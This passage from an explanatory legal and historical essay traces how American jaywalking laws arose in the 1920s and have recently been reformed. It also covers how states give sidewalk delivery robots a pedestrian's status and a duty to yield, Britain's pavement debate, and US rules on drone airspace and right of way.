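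The industry could also pressure newspapers directly. Roy Chapin, a founder of the Hudson Motor Company, recalled that around 1910 the *Chicago Tribune* refused to name any make of car in its columns. The city's dealers all withdrew their advertising, and the paper soon gave in. Norton says nobody can prove that advertising shaped the views of two other papers that were friendly to cars, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Cincinnati Enquirer*. The *Times* may simply have agreed with its readers.

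### The Los Angeles ordinance of 1925

Los Angeles had already tried rules without much preparation. According to Hill, the Automobile Club of Southern California got the police to issue a "no jaywalking" order in 1923 and paid to put up 60 signs along Broadway. The word did not appear in the city's traffic code, and most people ignored the signs.

The ordinance that succeeded came from the Los Angeles Traffic Commission, a private coalition of groups with a stake in traffic. Streetcar companies belonged to it, but motoring interests dominated, and its president was the top regional salesman for the carmaker Studebaker. In July 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old Harvard doctoral student who was spending the summer studying city traffic. McClintock told the press that the common-law rule giving everyone an equal right to all parts of the roadway "must give way before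 the requirements of modern transportation". The city council approved his draft in November, and it took effect in January 1925.

The ordinance required pedestrians on downtown streets to stay within the crosswalks and obey traffic signals, and those who did not could be fined. In return, it let them halt oncoming cars at crosswalks without signals by raising a hand, an authority many of them had never had. New York had given the same power in 1904 to anyone in charge of a restless horse. Hardly any pedestrians raised a hand to stop cars. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that nobody had been hurt doing so because no pedestrian believed the cars would stop.

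The ordinance's backers knew that Los Angeles pedestrians had ignored earlier rules, so they persuaded the city to delay full enforcement and used the time for publicity. E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club ran the campaign. Oil companies and the police helped distribute leaflets, and in the week before enforcement began, every radio station in the city broadcast nightly talks on the new rules. The club also proposed a bond issue to pay for pedestrian tunnels near schools. Voters approved it, and the club chose the first forty sites. The tunnels protected children and, as Lefferts pointed out, also let traffic move faster.

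When enforcement started, police mostly blew whistles instead of writing tickets. The offender looked up, found a crowd watching, and usually went back to the curb with a sheepish grin. Lefferts thought ridicule by fellow citizens worked better than any other method. At least two people fought back, and police arrested them at once. Pedestrians who were not ticketed never went to court, so they could not ask a judge to apply the common law and throw the rule out. By the following winter police were making arrests more freely, and a visiting reporter found that pedestrians had learned to obey the signals.

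Lefferts promoted the method to the National Safety Council in 1927, and car interests spread it through the US Department of Commerce. A national conference sponsored by the department produced a model traffic ordinance for cities to copy. Boing Boing's *Murder Machines* (2014), which includes an interview with Norton, dates the ordinance to 1927, though the published text is usually dated 1928. The ordinance was a little looser than the rules in downtown Los Angeles. Pedestrians could cross at crosswalks, and could cross elsewhere "when traffic permitted", which Norton takes to mean when there was no traffic. They therefore kept some access to the rest of the roadway but lost their priority there.

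Local officials in Washington disagreed sharply about how to treat pedestrians in the roadway. In March 1925 the city's commissioners appointed M. O. Eldridge, an AAA executive, as director of traffic. He gave "jaywalker" an official definition and wanted police to force offenders back to the curb so that onlookers would laugh at them. While Eldridge was on holiday, his deputy, I. C. Moller, announced that the city's job was to protect people in the streets, not humiliate them. Eldridge later dropped the word but ordered arrests. Police arrested 83 people, and 45 appeared in court. The judge found them all guilty but released them on condition that they join a "Careful Walkers' Club", which he had just founded.

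Other cities moved much more slowly. CBS News' *Jaywalking officially legalized in New York City* dates that city's ban on jaywalking to 1958, 35 years after the Scouts' cards, so New Yorkers had been called jaywalkers for a generation before it was an offence.

### Did the public choose the car?

Older histories gave public demand a larger role. John Rae, a leading historian of the American car, wrote of a "love affair with the motor vehicle". Scott Bottles, in a study of Los Angeles, concluded that the public had decided to favour cars as an alternative to mass transit. A 1987 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times similarly argues that, after the city council banned downtown parking in 1920, it soon became clear that most residents wanted car traffic to move more easily. According to the article, they saw the streetcar companies as inefficient and corrupt, and thought of the car as a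 democratic machine.

Norton denies that a democratic majority or a free market produced the change, but he and Bottles are partly answering different questions. Bottles explains why people preferred cars to streetcars, while Norton explains how walkers lost their place on the roadway. A person could want to own a car and still want to cross the street in the middle of the block. The explanations also overlap, since the popularity of cars in Los Angeles probably helped Lefferts's campaign. He admitted that restrictions on walking were not hard to sell to a "motor-minded" population. The historian Clay McShane puts more weight on city planners and motoring groups, who wanted to rebuild cities around the car whether or not most residents had asked for it.

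Cincinnati fits Norton's argument least well. Its residents voted directly on whether to restrain cars, and they refused by seven to one. The industry's money surely helped, but advertising alone seems unlikely to have produced that margin. Many people who did not drive must have found the plan too drastic. Still, the vote concerned only engines that cut out at 25 miles an hour. Norton describes no city where residents voted on giving up the right to cross mid-block. In Los Angeles the council made that decision, and the voters' role was to pay for the tunnels.

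Popular accounts can also overstate the industry's role. *Jaywalking in California* (Santos, Lutzker and Griswold, 2026) traces the concept of jaywalking to a motor-industry campaign to shift responsibility onto pedestrians. By Norton's own evidence, the word and several of the ordinances predate the industry's campaign. Police officers at busy junctions used "jaywalker" for people who ignored their signals, and some safety reformers wanted to control walkers because they thought it would save lives. Early safety weeks also blamed motorists, with parade floats that showed cars as demons. The industry took over an effort that others had begun, gave it money and a national organisation, and directed the blame at pedestrians.

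Norton also names physical danger as a cause, which required no campaign. A pedestrian who insisted on priority against a moving car risked death, while the driver risked much less. Parents taught their children to look both ways long before the Los Angeles ordinance, and pedestrians gave up their right to the road wherever drivers seemed likely to ignore it. Norton calls the physical threat the motorists' most persuasive claim to the road. Walkers' one advantage was their agility, and they kept slipping through gaps in traffic whatever the law said.

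Great Britain provides a rough test of how much jaywalking laws mattered, because crossing an ordinary road away from a crosswalk was never an offence there. Pedestrians may not use motorways, and they must stop if a police officer directing traffic tells them to, but otherwise they choose where to cross. They still wait for a gap in the traffic, much as Americans do. Cars could evidently take over most of the roadway without a jaywalking law, so the danger of traffic and the habits people formed in response probably explain much of the change in America too. The American rules also allowed the authorities to stop and punish pedestrians, and made it easier to blame them after a crash.

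Britain gave pedestrians further priority in January 2022, when a new edition of the Highway Code, the official guide to using the roads, ranked road users by how vulnerable they are in a crash, with pedestrians at the top. Under its guidance, those who can do the most harm should take the most care, which is close to what Potter had written about loaded wagons in Massachusetts. Drivers turning at a junction should also give way to anyone waiting to cross the side road. Failing to give way is not in itself an offence, but a court can take it into account.

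### Crossing the street legally again

Reform of American jaywalking laws has mostly been a response to policing. Virginia, Nevada and Kansas City relaxed their laws in 2021, according to Streetsblog California's *These U.S. Communities Are Making Safety Progress After Jaywalking Reform* (2022). California's legislature also passed a bill that year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on safety grounds. His reasons, reprinted in the California State Assembly's *AB 2147 Assembly Floor Analysis*, were that California had averaged 3,500 traffic deaths a year, about 30 per cent of them pedestrians, and that in 63 per cent of the fatal pedestrian crashes the pedestrian had broken a traffic rule or safety law. Those figures imply around 660 such deaths a year. But whether a pedestrian has broken a rule depends on what the rules are, and a pedestrian who has died cannot dispute the crash report.

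Newsom signed a narrower bill, the Freedom to Walk Act, in September 2022, and it took effect on 1 January 2023. An officer may no longer stop a pedestrian for the usual crossing offences unless a reasonably careful person would see an immediate danger of collision. The Act limits police authority but, as LAist points out, does not technically decriminalise jaywalking. A City of Sacramento *Roll Call Training Bulletin* tells officers not to stop people just for jaywalking when they can cross in reasonable safety. Norton, in an opinion piece summarised by Planetizen, objected that the police still have plenty of discretion and that cars still dominate the streets. Some people also fear that driverless cars will bring new limits on walking.

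New York City went further. Its council passed a bill in September 2024, which became law the next month after Mayor Eric Adams neither signed nor vetoed it, and took effect in February 2025. The New York City Council's *Local Law 98* (2024) allows pedestrians to cross any road except a limited-access highway at any point, and to cross against the signal. In both situations they must yield to traffic that has the right of way, but failing to yield is not a violation. Pedestrians have therefore regained full access to ordinary streets, but not priority. They still have a duty to take care, which could count against them if they sue a driver after a crash.

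The case for the change rested on unequal enforcement. In 2024 New York police issued only 867 jaywalking summonses in a city of more than eight million people, and 93 per cent went to Black or Hispanic people, according to the New York City Council's *Decriminalizing Everyday Behavior*. Five police precincts were in the top quarter for summonses but the bottom quarter for crashes involving pedestrians, so officers were not consistently writing tickets where people were getting hurt. The sponsor of California's Act had similarly argued that tickets there went disproportionately to people of colour and people on low incomes, who could not afford fines that often came to hundreds of dollars, according to the Office of Assemblymember Ting's *Ting Bill Reforming California's Jaywalking Laws Signed by Governor* (2022).

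Opponents of decriminalizing jaywalking in New York could cite pedestrian deaths. West Side Spirit's *Jaywalking to Be Fully Decriminalized in NYC* reports that 200 New Yorkers had died in five years while crossing mid-block or against the signal, about 34 per cent of all pedestrian deaths. These deaths, which happened while jaywalking was illegal, show that such crossings can be dangerous, but not that the threat of a ticket prevented any deaths.

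Evidence on what happened after the reforms is thin, and most of it consists of simple before-and-after counts:

- **Nevada:** 85 pedestrians died in 2021, against 82 the year before. America Walks' *The Progress of Jaywalking Reform* regards the difference as noise, since all traffic deaths in the state rose by 18 per cent.
- **Virginia:** Pedestrian deaths and injuries in 2021 were typical of recent years. Streetsblog California quotes one observer who thought most Virginians probably did not know the law had changed.
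- **Denver and Virginia Beach:** The New York City Council's analysts found no clear sign that reform had increased crashes involving pedestrians.
- **California:** Pedestrian deaths fell from 1,208 to 1,057 in the law's first year, according to Market Urbanism, a blog that favours the reform. They also fell nationally.

Critics in California cited a different figure, from Los Angeles, where police blamed unsafe crossings for 19 of the 26 pedestrian deaths recorded by 7 August 2023, Fox News reported. That is 73 per cent, not far above the 63 per cent that Newsom had quoted for the whole state under the old law. The total is so small that the share would have been about 62 per cent if police had blamed unsafe crossings for three fewer deaths. The city was also on course for fewer pedestrian deaths than in 2022.

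Longer trends give little support to the idea that jaywalking laws kept Americans safe. Naumann, West and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*, found that the US pedestrian death rate rose by 50 per cent between 2013 and 2022, while the median change in 27 other high-income countries was a fall of 24.7 per cent. Nearly all of the US rise came before the jaywalking reforms. Countries differ in vehicles, speeds and road design as well as crossing rules, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one law.

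The effect on police stops is just as uncertain. Santos and colleagues found that California police stopped Black pedestrians disproportionately for jaywalking, but their data cover 2018 to 2022, ending just before the new law took effect. One person America Walks interviewed in Nevada had the impression that police there had lost interest in enforcing the rule. California may provide a better answer on safety, because section 21949.5 of its Vehicle Code requires the Highway Patrol to report to the legislature by 1 January 2028 on whether the reform has affected pedestrians.

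## Delivery robots on sidewalks: the status of a pedestrian, with a duty to yield

American sidewalks stayed mostly free of machines after cars took over most of the roadway. In 2017 Virginia passed the first state law allowing delivery robots on them, according to FindLaw's *Should Sidewalk Robots Have Legal Rights as Pedestrians?* Vehicles generally have to stay off sidewalks, so legislators gave the robots the rights and duties of pedestrians instead of classing them as vehicles. A robot may go where a pedestrian may go, and in most versions of the law drivers must let it cross as they would a pedestrian, but it has to yield to anyone on foot or in a wheelchair.

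Other states soon passed similar laws. *Are Robots Coming to a Sidewalk Near You?* (rkaufman, 2021), a summary for the planning site Planetizen, counted 32 bills in 27 states since 2017, and 21 states that had legalised at least some of the robots. Six months earlier, a Starship executive had put the number of states at ten, plus Washington, DC, according to *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"* (Kingson, 2021). The laws were probably not spreading as fast as these figures suggest, and the two sources may have counted different things.

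### Sentences first written for the Segway

The Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices; operation on sidewalks and shared-use paths* (2017) amended a section of state law that already covered riders of bicycles and "electric personal assistive mobility devices", the legal name for self-balancing two-wheelers such as the Segway. On a sidewalk, those riders had a pedestrian's rights and duties and had to yield to any pedestrian. The amendment applied both rules to delivery robots in nearly the same words. It also required each robot to weigh under 50 pounds without cargo, travel no faster than 10 miles an hour, and have an operator controlling or monitoring it.

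In Virginia, a cyclist or Segway rider must give an audible signal before overtaking a pedestrian, but the state's rules for delivery robots leave out this duty.

Wisconsin's Act 13 likewise added robots to existing lists of pedestrians, cyclists and Segway riders. In 1888, by contrast, Britain's Parliament declared the bicycle a carriage, which kept it off footpaths.

The borrowed rule suits a Segway better than a robot. A Segway rider who is in someone's way can hear the complaint, step off and drag the machine aside. A robot's operator may be in another building, and a pedestrian may be able to reach that person only through the contact details on the robot's plate.

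| State and year | Status of the robot | What it owes people on the sidewalk |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2017 | Rights and duties of a pedestrian | Yield to any pedestrian |
| Florida, 2017 | Rights and duties of a pedestrian | Yield, and not unreasonably interfere |
| Wisconsin, Act 13 | Named beside pedestrians in the crossing rules | Yield to a pedestrian |
| Pennsylvania, 2020 | A pedestrian by definition, and not a vehicle | Yield to pedestrians and cyclists, or safely navigate around them |
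| Virginia, since 2020 | Rights and duties of a pedestrian | Yield, or otherwise not unreasonably interfere |
| Louisiana, 2026 | Rights and duties of a pedestrian or bicyclist | Yield to all other lawful traffic or not obstruct it, and not unreasonably interfere |

Under Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025), a robot must yield to pedestrians and must not unreasonably interfere with them. Virginia's current rule, in the Code of Virginia's *Use of roller skates and skateboards on sidewalks and shared-use paths*, requires a robot either to yield or to avoid unreasonable interference. If a robot in Virginia keeps rolling while a pedestrian steps around it, it has not yielded, but its owner could argue that it complied because the interference was reasonable.

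Pennsylvania expanded the meaning of "pedestrian" to include delivery robots. The state transportation department's bulletin *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021) lists three kinds of pedestrian: an individual on foot, a person with a mobility-related disability in a wheelchair or similar device, and a personal delivery device. The device can weigh up to 550 pounds unloaded. Under Pennsylvania Statutes' *Equipment* (2020), it can be up to 32 inches wide, 42 inches long and six feet tall. It may travel at up to 12 miles an hour on a sidewalk and 25 on a road. According to FindLaw, Starship's robot weighs 44 pounds and has a top speed of 3.7 miles an hour, so Pennsylvania allows robots more than twelve times as heavy and, on sidewalks, more than three times as fast.

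Read literally, the definition also obliges Pennsylvania's robots to yield to one another, with no rule for which of them goes first. This can matter in practice. Camron Bridgford, a consultant who worked on a trial of delivery robots in four cities, was eating outdoors in Miami when she saw two robots block each other's way until one backed up, according to Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026)

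Wisconsin law requires drivers to yield to a delivery robot crossing at a crosswalk without signals, and forbids them to overtake another car that has stopped for one. Drivers turning on a red light must also yield to a robot lawfully in the crosswalk. The robot has no priority over pedestrians, and its operator may not let it suddenly leave the curb when a car is too close for the driver to yield easily.

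Robots rank lower in Texas and Louisiana. The Texas Statutes require a robot to yield to all other traffic, which on its face includes a car turning across its path. Louisiana's Act 437, in force since 29 May 2026, is similar but harder to interpret. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 606* (2026), which became the act, gives a robot the legal rights of a pedestrian or bicyclist, but lets its operator run it only if it yields to or does not obstruct other lawful traffic. It also exempts the robot from any duty that would "unreasonably burden" its operation, an exemption pedestrians do not have. The act also allows robots that go no faster than 20 miles an hour to use the sides of roads with speed limits of up to 55, where the previous maximum was 35, and no longer requires robots to show lights at night.

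### A wheelchair, a robot and a turning car

Suppose a wheelchair user is crossing a street on the walk signal. A robot is waiting on the curb ramp at the far corner to cross the other way, and a driver is waiting to turn right across the crosswalk.

In Wisconsin, drivers must yield to wheelchair users and to robots crossing on the signal, and a robot's operator must make sure that it yields to wheelchair users, so wheelchair users come first, then robots, then cars. The order is the same in Pennsylvania, which defines the robot as a pedestrian, so drivers owe it what they owe any other pedestrian. Under Pennsylvania's operating rules, reprinted by the legal research site Counsel Stack, a robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk must yield to pedestrians and cyclists "or safely navigate around" them. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, a page for companies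 that want a permit, lists only the duty to yield.

Now suppose the robot detects the wheelchair and stops. When two paths cross, stopping lets the other user go first. On a ramp, the robot is already in the space that the wheelchair user needs, so it can yield only by moving away. If its software makes it stand still whenever a person comes close, the wheelchair user cannot leave the street, and the driver has to wait too. All three are still waiting when the signal changes. Emily Ackerman was in much the same position in Pittsburgh, though the robot in her way had apparently stopped before she got there.

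There is rarely room to go around a robot on a curb ramp. The 2010 federal accessibility standards require curb ramps to be at least 36 inches wide, and the largest robot Pennsylvania allows would leave four inches free on a ramp of that width.

Neither Wisconsin nor Pennsylvania has a rule written for a robot parked on a ramp that a wheelchair user needs, but one could argue under either state's law that the robot is at fault. In Wisconsin, the operator has a general duty of due care as well as the duty to yield. In Pennsylvania, the parked robot has neither let the wheelchair user through nor navigated around anyone. Virginia's law is clearer because, since 2020, the Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* has required that a robot "not block any public rights-of-way", meaning the public ways themselves. A court applying that rule would only have to decide whether the robot was in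 the way, not who was going first.

The duties fall on the company and its operators. Pennsylvania Statutes' *Definitions* (2020) does not count the customer who ordered the delivery, or anyone who only dispatches the robot, as an "operator". Fines can be small. In Wisconsin, the forfeiture for breaking the sidewalk rules is at most $20, according to the Wisconsin Legislature. A first offence of disobeying a crossing signal carries a forfeiture of $2 to $20, the same as for a pedestrian, although a company with a fleet can commit the offence far more often than one person can.

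A wheelchair user hurt by a robot would have to claim damages, and would probably still have to prove carelessness, as in *Macomber v. Nichols*. Showing that the robot failed to yield as required would help prove it. Pennsylvania requires companies to carry liability insurance of at least $100,000 per incident, under Pennsylvania Statutes' *Insurance and liability* (2020). Florida and Virginia set the same minimum but apply it to a company's "combined operations", so a company with five hundred robots needs no more coverage than a company with one.

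None of this gets the robot off the ramp before the light changes. The Pennsylvania Statutes (2020) require a company applying for permission to describe how a police officer or other emergency responder can stop or disable its robots. The application rule gives ordinary pedestrians no such control, and stopping the robot would not have helped Ackerman, who needed a stationary robot to move.

### What people have met on the sidewalk

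Several other people with disabilities or injuries have complained about the robots since Ackerman did. In 2025 a robot collided with a disabled man on a Los Angeles street. Emily Green, an 18-year-old wheelchair user in Britain, says a Starship robot hit her. Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking attendant in Arizona, sued Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down and fractured her spine. Both women's cases appear in 商傳媒's *矽谷科技遊說英國政府成功 擬開放送貨機器人上人行道引爭議* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a British investigation. Starship says that accidents are extremely rare and that its fleet is fully insured.

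Even if delivery robots rarely block people's way, the incidents can add up. Starship says it has made more than 11 million deliveries. If its robots had blocked someone on one delivery in ten thousand, that would be about 1,100 incidents. This rate is hypothetical, because the company's total doesn't include a count of such encounters.

Coco, the only company operating delivery robots in Santa Monica, runs 50 to 100 of them. Trevor Thomas, who manages the city's programme, told Next City that complaints were "pretty infrequent". Occasionally someone reports that a robot treated them "brusquely". This suggests that the problem is small, but complaints are a poor measure of obstruction. A person has to know where to send one and think it worth the trouble, and a wheelchair user who turns back and takes another route without complaining does not appear in the records.

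People may also be yielding to the robots. 商傳媒 mentions research in which pedestrians often adjusted their movements slightly for the robots, which sometimes braked hard or behaved unpredictably. The summary gives no numbers, but the finding is plausible, because people have good reason to step aside when they don't know what a robot will do. Such an encounter would look smooth on video and generate no complaint, even though the robot had the duty to yield. It is also harder on people who cannot step aside. The British walking charity Living Streets argues in *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* that a white cane or guide dog cannot reliably detect the robots.

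In the four cities where Bridgford worked, the largest obstacles were missing sidewalks, bad curb ramps and poor maintenance. Residents asked why their city was bothering with robots when their children could not walk safely to school. Where a street has only one usable ramp, wheelchair users and robots have to share it.

In the first days of September 2026, Becca Ostien was running in Chicago when she filmed a crowd of Coco robots blocking the sidewalk, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) places the scene in Lincoln Park, on the city's North Side. Coco said a "sidewalk deployment error" had made several robots change route at once as they left their station to start the day. It said staff had cleared them within minutes, and that it had since fixed the routing fault and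 added safeguards. Earlier in the year, two robots, one belonging to Coco and the other to Serve Robotics, had crashed into Chicago bus shelters.

Coco's robots blocked the sidewalk only briefly, and neither report mentions an injury, but the incident exposes a gap in the usual statute, which deals with one robot meeting one person. Robots that share a routing system can all take the same wrong turn at once, which pedestrians seldom do. In a report that Kingson quotes, the National Association of City Transportation Officials had warned that delivery services could "flood sidewalks with bots". That warning was about rival companies failing to coordinate, whereas the robots in Lincoln Park all belonged to one company.

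### The case for the robots

Operators argue mainly that the robots reduce delivery costs and traffic. Ahti Heinla, a co-founder of Starship, says a robot delivery costs about $3 to $4 less than a delivery by a person, according to 商傳媒. A robot needs no van, parking space or engine. Kingson reports that a Starship robot holds about three bags of groceries or half a dozen pizzas, which is enough for most household orders. Supporters expect fewer delivery vans idling in traffic.

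The number of van trips the robots save depends on what they replace. A robot that replaces a bicycle delivery saves no van trip and adds a machine to the sidewalk. Results in the English city of Leeds were mixed. One supermarket stopped using the robots because they could not cross a busy road. A Greek takeaway found human couriers quicker, since a robot carried one order at a time and the customer had to come outside for it. Starship promises 555 skilled jobs in Britain, which has about 295,000 delivery couriers.

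The companies also offer cities information about their sidewalks, since a robot that travels the same route every day can record where the pavement is cracked, steep or blocked. Next City found robot companies more willing than driverless-car companies to share data with local governments. Washington, DC and West Hollywood are working with robot companies to track sidewalk problems and raise money, and Coco and Robot.com are investing in tools to make sidewalks more accessible.

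The money may be worth more than the data, since Bridgford's residents already knew that their sidewalks were broken. A map of bad ramps helps wheelchair users plan a route, but repairing the ramps still takes money.

### Cities, states and the power to say no

Some cities banned or limited the robots early. San Francisco capped permits in 2017. Kingson calls this a ban but notes that the city made an exception for a test of Serve, then a robot owned by the delivery company Postmates. Toronto barred the robots in 2021, and 商傳媒 reports a ban in Ottawa as well.

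It also lists Chicago, which is hard to reconcile with Coco's robots running daily routes there in September. At least two companies had robots on Chicago's sidewalks in 2026, and thousands of people had signed a petition to pause them. The robots were still spreading elsewhere in North America, and Vancouver had begun a trial.

Companies that want to operate statewide would rather persuade one legislature than dozens of city councils. In 2020 Amazon and FedEx lobbied for robot bills in more than a dozen states, and six became law, according to a *Wired* report that FindLaw summarises. The bills were similar, and some barred cities from making their own rules. Pennsylvania's bill passed later that year, mainly with Republican votes, and became law without the governor's signature, according to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*.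 Democrats called it a job killer. Accessibility advocates, pedestrian groups and the Teamsters union, which represents many delivery drivers, led the opposition to such bills.

States differ in how much power they have left to local government:

- **Wisconsin:** A municipality may ban robots from some or all of its sidewalks, a power it already had over Segways.
- **Virginia:** A locality may ban them from designated sidewalks if it puts up signs. It may not license or tax them, set design rules, or ban them from the edges of slow roads where no sidewalk is available.
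- **Pennsylvania:** A municipality may ban them only where it finds that they would be a hazard, and only after consulting the company.
- **Louisiana:** Local governments could ban robots in the interest of public safety until May 2026. They can now only regulate them, as the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2026) explains.
- **New Hampshire:** No local authority may ban them. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*, it may impose reasonable restrictions after hearing from those affected.

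Companies have a fair argument for uniform rules, since a robot can cross a town boundary during a delivery. But sidewalks vary from block to block, and local officials are more likely than state legislators to know which corner has only one good ramp. Pennsylvania Statutes' *Local regulation* (2026) leaves the state's municipalities slightly more power than Bennett and colleagues feared. Pittsburgh could close a dangerous corner to robots, but only after making a finding about the hazard, and its power to set other operating rules is very narrow.

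The state kept some control. A company new to Pennsylvania normally starts with a phase of 90 to 180 days in which an operator must stay within 30 feet of the robot and keep it in sight. This resembles the 1865 requirement for a walking attendant, but at a sixth of the distance and for only a few months. Afterwards the state may allow the operator to monitor the robot remotely, if the operator can take over. A company that can certify safe operation elsewhere may skip the first phase.

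### British pavements

Britain has had delivery robots since 2016, when Starship began trials in Greenwich, but it still has no law that deals with them by name. The Highway Act of 1835 bans carriages from footpaths at the side of the road, so the old argument about what counts as a carriage matters again. In a February 2025 letter, *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots*, the transport minister wrote that the robots were probably "mechanically propelled" vehicles in law, and perhaps motor vehicles too, but that only the courts could decide. Living Streets (2026) asked the transport secretary in June what legal basis, if any, the robots had for operating.

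Simon Lightwood, another transport minister, told Parliament in May that the government had not approved any robot operation in the UK, in an answer headed *Delivery Services* (Lightwood, 2026). In July he promised trials under powers in the Regulating for Growth Bill and said local leaders would decide whether to take part. He said the trials would examine the effect on vulnerable pedestrians in particular, and that the government would consult the public before making any permanent rules.

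Lightwood also said that the robots already on pavements operated in partnership with the local authority. Living Streets disputes this and claims that some companies had started without the council's consent, according to Road Safety GB's *Living Streets raises concerns over delivery robots operating on UK pavements* (2026).

In October 2026 the charity Living Streets called for an outright ban on delivery robots. It said they were operating in Leeds, Barnsley, Milton Keynes, Sunderland, Reading, Bristol and Cambridge, and would soon be in London, Stockton-on-Tees and Nottingham (Business Matters, *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread*, 2026). The charity cited a YouGov poll in which 60 per cent of people said the robots should not be on pavements, and four in five thought they could cause problems for blind people and those with limited mobility. Its own campaign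 page, *My pavements are not for sale*, gives the first figure as half. Neither source gives the poll's sample size or date, and many of the people polled may never have encountered a robot. Miki Kuusi, the chief executive of Deliveroo, says such fears fade once people see the robots at work.

Starship has lobbied ministers to change the law, Warnes (2026) reported in *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements*, an openDemocracy investigation based on government emails released under freedom of information law. According to 商傳媒's summary, the Department for Transport had wanted central government to regulate the robots uniformly, while Starship pressed for councils to have more say. In America, Amazon and FedEx had asked for local governments to have less say. The difference makes sense if companies prefer whichever level of government is more likely to let them operate.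 Councils in Leeds and Cambridgeshire had reported very positive responses from residents, but ministers had yet to approve anything.

In October, Deliveroo was also preparing to go ahead without waiting for the bill, sending out its first robots, made by Coco, from Canary Wharf in east London within weeks. It planned to start only in areas where the council allowed them, but a council's permission does not settle whether the Act of 1835 forbids them.

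## Aircraft and drones: who may fly over land and who must give way

A delivery drone stays off the sidewalk, but it has to fly over other people's land. Under an old common-law maxim, whoever owned land also owned the air above it, to any height. Applied literally, this would have let any landowner along a route bar airlines from flying over their property.

The US Supreme Court rejected the maxim in *United States v. Causby* (1946). Thomas Lee Causby and his wife Tinie raised chickens on 2.8 acres near a small airport outside Greensboro, North Carolina. In 1942 the federal government leased use of the airport, and heavy four-engined bombers began coming in over the farm. The approved glide path crossed the property at 83 feet, 67 feet above the house and 18 feet above the tallest tree. The noise and the glare of the landing lights kept the family awake. On some days six to ten chickens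 flew into the walls in fright and died. The Causbys lost about 150 birds and had to give up the business.

Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the old doctrine "has no place in the modern world", because Congress had made the air a public highway. But Congress had opened only the air above the minimum safe altitudes set by regulators, which then ranged from 300 to 1,000 feet depending on the aircraft, the terrain and the time of day. The bombers flew far below those altitudes. Douglas held that a landowner owns at least as much of the space above the ground as he can occupy or use in connection with the land. Flights through that space take the owner's property if they are so low and so frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land. The government therefore owed the Causbys compensation. Two of the seven justices who took part dissented.

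Douglas did not set a height at which a landowner's airspace ends. After the case was sent back, the lower court set the limit for this farm at 365 feet, or 300 feet above the tallest tree, and awarded the Causbys $1,435. That figure did not automatically apply to other properties, because the test depends on how the flights affect the land below.

For decades the vagueness mattered mainly to people who lived near airports. Except when taking off or landing, airplanes must generally stay 1,000 feet above the obstacles in a town and 500 feet away from people and buildings in the country. Small drones normally have to stay below 400 feet, so they spend nearly every flight in air that the landowner may partly own. A single drone passing over a garden is much less of a nuisance than a bomber, and the owner would struggle to show any interference. The owner would have a stronger case against a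 company that sent dozens a day along the same route. *Causby* was a claim for compensation from the government, so a homeowner suing a delivery company would have to claim trespass or nuisance.

Courts have had few chances to say how *Causby* applies to drones. In 2015 William Merideth shot down a drone over his property in Kentucky. The drone's owner, John David Boggs, asked a federal court to declare that it had been in navigable airspace and so could not have been trespassing. In 2017 the judge ruled that the case did not belong in federal court and dismissed it without deciding whether the drone had trespassed.

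### Federal air, local ground

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flight safety and the use of navigable airspace throughout the United States, and treats drones as aircraft. States and cities keep their ordinary powers over land use, privacy, trespass and policing. A city can stop people from launching drones in its parks, for example, but it cannot write its own traffic rules for the air above them.

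In 2016, the city of Newton, Massachusetts, banned drone flights below 400 feet over private land without the owner's permission. Federal rules kept most drones under 400 feet, so the ban left them almost nowhere to fly. A federal court struck it down in 2017. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a narrower Texas law that barred drones from flying below 400 feet over prisons, sports venues and critical infrastructure. States therefore seem able to protect particular sites, but a town that tries to keep drones out of all its airspace is likely to lose in court.

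Delivery robot companies asked state legislatures to preempt city rules. A federal regulator, the FAA, already oversees drones, so drone companies have concentrated on changing its rules.

### Less able to manoeuvre, first to go

Section 91.113 of the federal aviation regulations sets the basic order of priority in the air. When two aircraft of different kinds converge, the one less able to get out of the way goes first. A balloon has priority over every other kind of aircraft because its pilot can barely steer. A glider, which has no engine to climb away with, has priority over airships, airplanes and helicopters, and an airship has priority over airplanes and helicopters. An aircraft in distress has priority over all others.

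Other rules apply when the aircraft are of the same kind:

- **Converging:** the aircraft on the other's right has priority.
- **Head-on:** both pilots turn right.
- **Overtaking:** the aircraft in front has priority, and the faster one passes on its right.
- **Landing:** an aircraft on its final approach has priority over others in flight, and if two are approaching, the lower one lands first.

Massachusetts carters followed a similar principle, but only out of courtesy. A light cart usually made room for a heavy load.

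Section 91.113 also requires every pilot, including one who has priority, to "see and avoid" other aircraft whenever the weather permits. According to *Right-of-way Rules*, a summary by the FAA-funded research alliance ASSURE, the priority order is based partly on the idea that pilots can see one another and partly on each type of aircraft's ability to get out of the way.

The FAA put small drones at the bottom of this order in 2016, in Part 107, its regulations for drones that weigh less than 55 pounds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules* (2024), a small drone must yield to all aircraft and may not pass over, under or ahead of one "unless well clear". ASSURE points out that it must yield even to an aircraft that is overtaking it, although among crewed aircraft the one in front would have priority. The FAA set no order of priority for two small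 drones that meet and left their operators to use their best judgment, according to the agency's explanation, which the law firm Rupprecht Law reproduces.

Part 107 requires the operator to be able to see the drone and scan the sky around it, so a person on the ground does the seeing and avoiding that a pilot would do from a cockpit. This doesn't work when the drone flies beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), so an operator who wants to fly that way needs an individual waiver and must explain how the drone will avoid other aircraft. By December 2025 the FAA had granted more than 1,000 such waivers, some of them for police drones, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

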